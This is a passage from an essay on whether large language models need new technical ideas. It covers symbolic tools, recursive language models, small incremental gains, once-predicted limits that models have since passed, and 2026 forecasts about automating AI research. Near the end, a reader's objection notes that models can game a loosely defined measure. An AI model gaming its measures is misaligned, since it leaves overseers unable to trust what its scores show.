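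Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks need to work with symbolic software, such as rules, databases and programs that follow exact steps. Neural networks are good at guessing what a messy sentence means, but programs are more reliable at arithmetic. In July 2025, Marcus wrote that the newest models had vindicated his view because they did better on hard problems when they could run code.

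The evidence for combining LLMs with symbolic tools is strong. Running code helped o4-mini with River Crossing and GPT-5.5 with office files, and Lean makes the proofs of 2026 much more trustworthy. But in these cases the symbolic part is in the harness, the software around the LLM, and the LLM itself works as before. If that counts as a hybrid, the new technology already exists as better tools. Marcus wants a more thorough hybrid, in which explicit facts and rules are part of the system's own reasoning. No such system has yet matched LLMs at general work.

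*Recursive Language Models* (Alex Zhang, Tim Kraska and Omar Khattab, 2025) introduced a way to address LLMs' weakness on long inputs by changing only the harness. The software stores a long document outside the context window, as data in a Python session. The model writes code to search the document and cut it into pieces, calls a fresh copy of itself on each piece, and combines the answers, without reading the whole document itself. The harness that solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks took a similar approach.

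One test of recursive models uses questions about pairs of entries in a long list, so the work grows with the square of the list's length. GPT-5 scored below 0.1% on its own and 58% as a recursive model. The recursive version also correctly answered 91% of questions about collections of 1,000 documents, which contained 6 to 11 million tokens, far too many for GPT-5's context window. GPT-5 itself was unchanged in both cases. However, answering questions about a long text is much easier to divide into parts than writing one, because an answer about page 12 rarely depends on the wording of page 80.

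### Progress by many small improvements

Most measurable progress in LLMs has come from smaller changes, not the single invention that people often picture when they say a new technology is needed. In the NanoGPT speedrun, an open contest to train a small LLM to a fixed standard as fast as possible, entrants cut the training time fifteenfold through 21 separate changes, which together covered almost every part of the model and its training.

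Patel commissioned the Princeton student Jerry Han to study what improved pretraining between 2019 and 2026. Han compared the effects of public collections of training text and architectures from those years, and found that the text explained more of the improvement. The main advances were better ways to filter text and generate artificial text. Architecture therefore mattered less than the word "breakthrough" suggests, at least in pretraining. The study doesn't cover reinforcement learning or what the companies keep secret.

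Even the transformer was less sudden than it looks. Patel (2026) notes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that many researchers had seen the value of attention, the transformer's central mechanism, before the 2017 paper that introduced it. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

But small improvements don't make new ideas unnecessary. *AGI, ASI, A*I* (2026), a blog post on whether better algorithms are needed, considers what would have happened if researchers had decided three years earlier that they needed no new ideas. They would have had no reasoning models and much less use of tools. The post quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying that half of the company's effort goes into scaling, and John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that "it's hard to know what we need".

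### Limits that models have passed

In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025), Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who was about to join Anthropic, asks anyone who believes in a fundamental limit to write it down in advance and to admit they were wrong if a model passes it. He had made this mistake himself around 2021, when he was sure that predicting the next token could never produce text that stayed coherent for more than a few paragraphs. The table lists that limit and four others he discusses, with what has happened to each.

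| Supposed limit of LLMs | What happened |
|---|---|
| They can't stay coherent beyond a few paragraphs | With a harness, models write 100,000-word stories, though with many small contradictions |
| They can't generalise from a few examples | In a test of visual puzzles, OpenAI's o3 solved new ones from fewer than four examples each, at great expense |
| They can't do better than their training data | Models trained on chess games by weak players went on to play better than those players |
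| They can't reason beyond a fixed number of steps | Models that write out their working can take many more steps |
| They can't produce new knowledge | In 2026, models proved theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades |

Carlini thought in March 2025 that the last of these limits might hold. AI passed it within about a year, and people have since proposed a new one. Patel quotes Ord, who wrote after the results of 2026 that there is very little evidence that AI can "ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematical enquiry". That may be a real limit, and it resembles a complaint about AI writing, since a good essayist also has to find a question worth asking. But earlier limits didn't last, so I wouldn't rely on this one for long.

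Past failed predictions don't prove that the next one will fail. Carlini still expected some fundamental obstacle, but had no idea what it would be. He compares AI to the American space programme. In 1969, someone who looked at the previous ten years could reasonably have expected a base on the moon and people on Mars. Funding then fell, and half a century later nobody had returned to the moon. AI progress also depends on rapidly growing budgets, so it could slow without any technical limit if investors lose patience.

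He advised keeping wide margins of error. He wouldn't have been surprised if LLMs surpassed human experts at most intellectual work within three to five years, or if after five years they were only better and cheaper in ordinary ways. But he would become much more doubtful of rapid progress if models hadn't begun to help train their successors within a year or two. Models have since begun to do so. According to Patel, METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing twice as fast on well-scoped tasks as a year earlier, probably mostly because its researchers used AI.

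### What informed people expect

In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published in March 2025, 76% of 475 respondents, mostly academics, thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at intellectual work in general. A technology could fall well short of AGI and still write excellent reports, so the survey doesn't prove that experts consider LLMs a dead end, though people often cite it as proof. The survey also came before most of the results in mathematics, and it is unclear whether "current approaches" includes new ways of training the same network.

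The best-known forecasts of November 2026 are about AI that automates AI research. Earlier in the year, Patel thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, but he changed his mind over three months. He then brought together Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026).

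| Forecaster | Subject of the forecast | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Patel | AI as good as the best people at AI research | Within a couple of years |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, possibly in 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | Full automation of AI research | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
| Erdil | Runaway progress from AI that improves AI | 10% to 20% within three years |
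| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Patel's main reason is how quickly AI went from failing at four-digit addition in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026. He thinks AI research suits these models even better than mathematics does, because mathematicians want theories that people can understand, while an AI company only needs to know which of a thousand tweaks makes training more efficient, which it can measure. Erdil, however, thinks that with a fixed supply of computing power and real data, better AI researchers might run out of large improvements quite soon, and that the evidence doesn't justify much confidence that they won't.

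None of them claims that today's technology is sufficient. Patel says that current models are worse than people at almost everything, and expects automated researchers to make as much progress in one year as between GPT-3 and GPT-6. Kokotajlo expects that weaknesses such as the need for enormous amounts of data will disappear as research speeds up. On this view, LLMs will help to invent whatever is missing. Someone could accept Patel's dates and still believe that good writing needs a new way of learning.

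The forecasts also don't cover writing in particular, and an objection that Patel answers shows why writing might lag behind. Cindy Wu, a reader, wrote that somebody has to define a measure before a model can improve on it, and that most of the work is turning vague ideas into something a model can't game. Patel replied that researchers can use general measures, such as how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen, and that better learning methods then carry over to other work, as the transformer did after its inventors built it for translation. That is plausible for learning methods but less reassuring about taste, because researchers couldn't tell from a model's video game results that its paragraphs had become harder to read.

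Patel's June 2026 interview with Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, has a part headed "Good writing requires theory of mind that AI still lacks". Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people know and think, and a writer needs it to tell where a reader will get lost. If lacking it is what limits AI writing, models may need far more practice with real readers' reactions, which take much longer to collect than the results of running a program.
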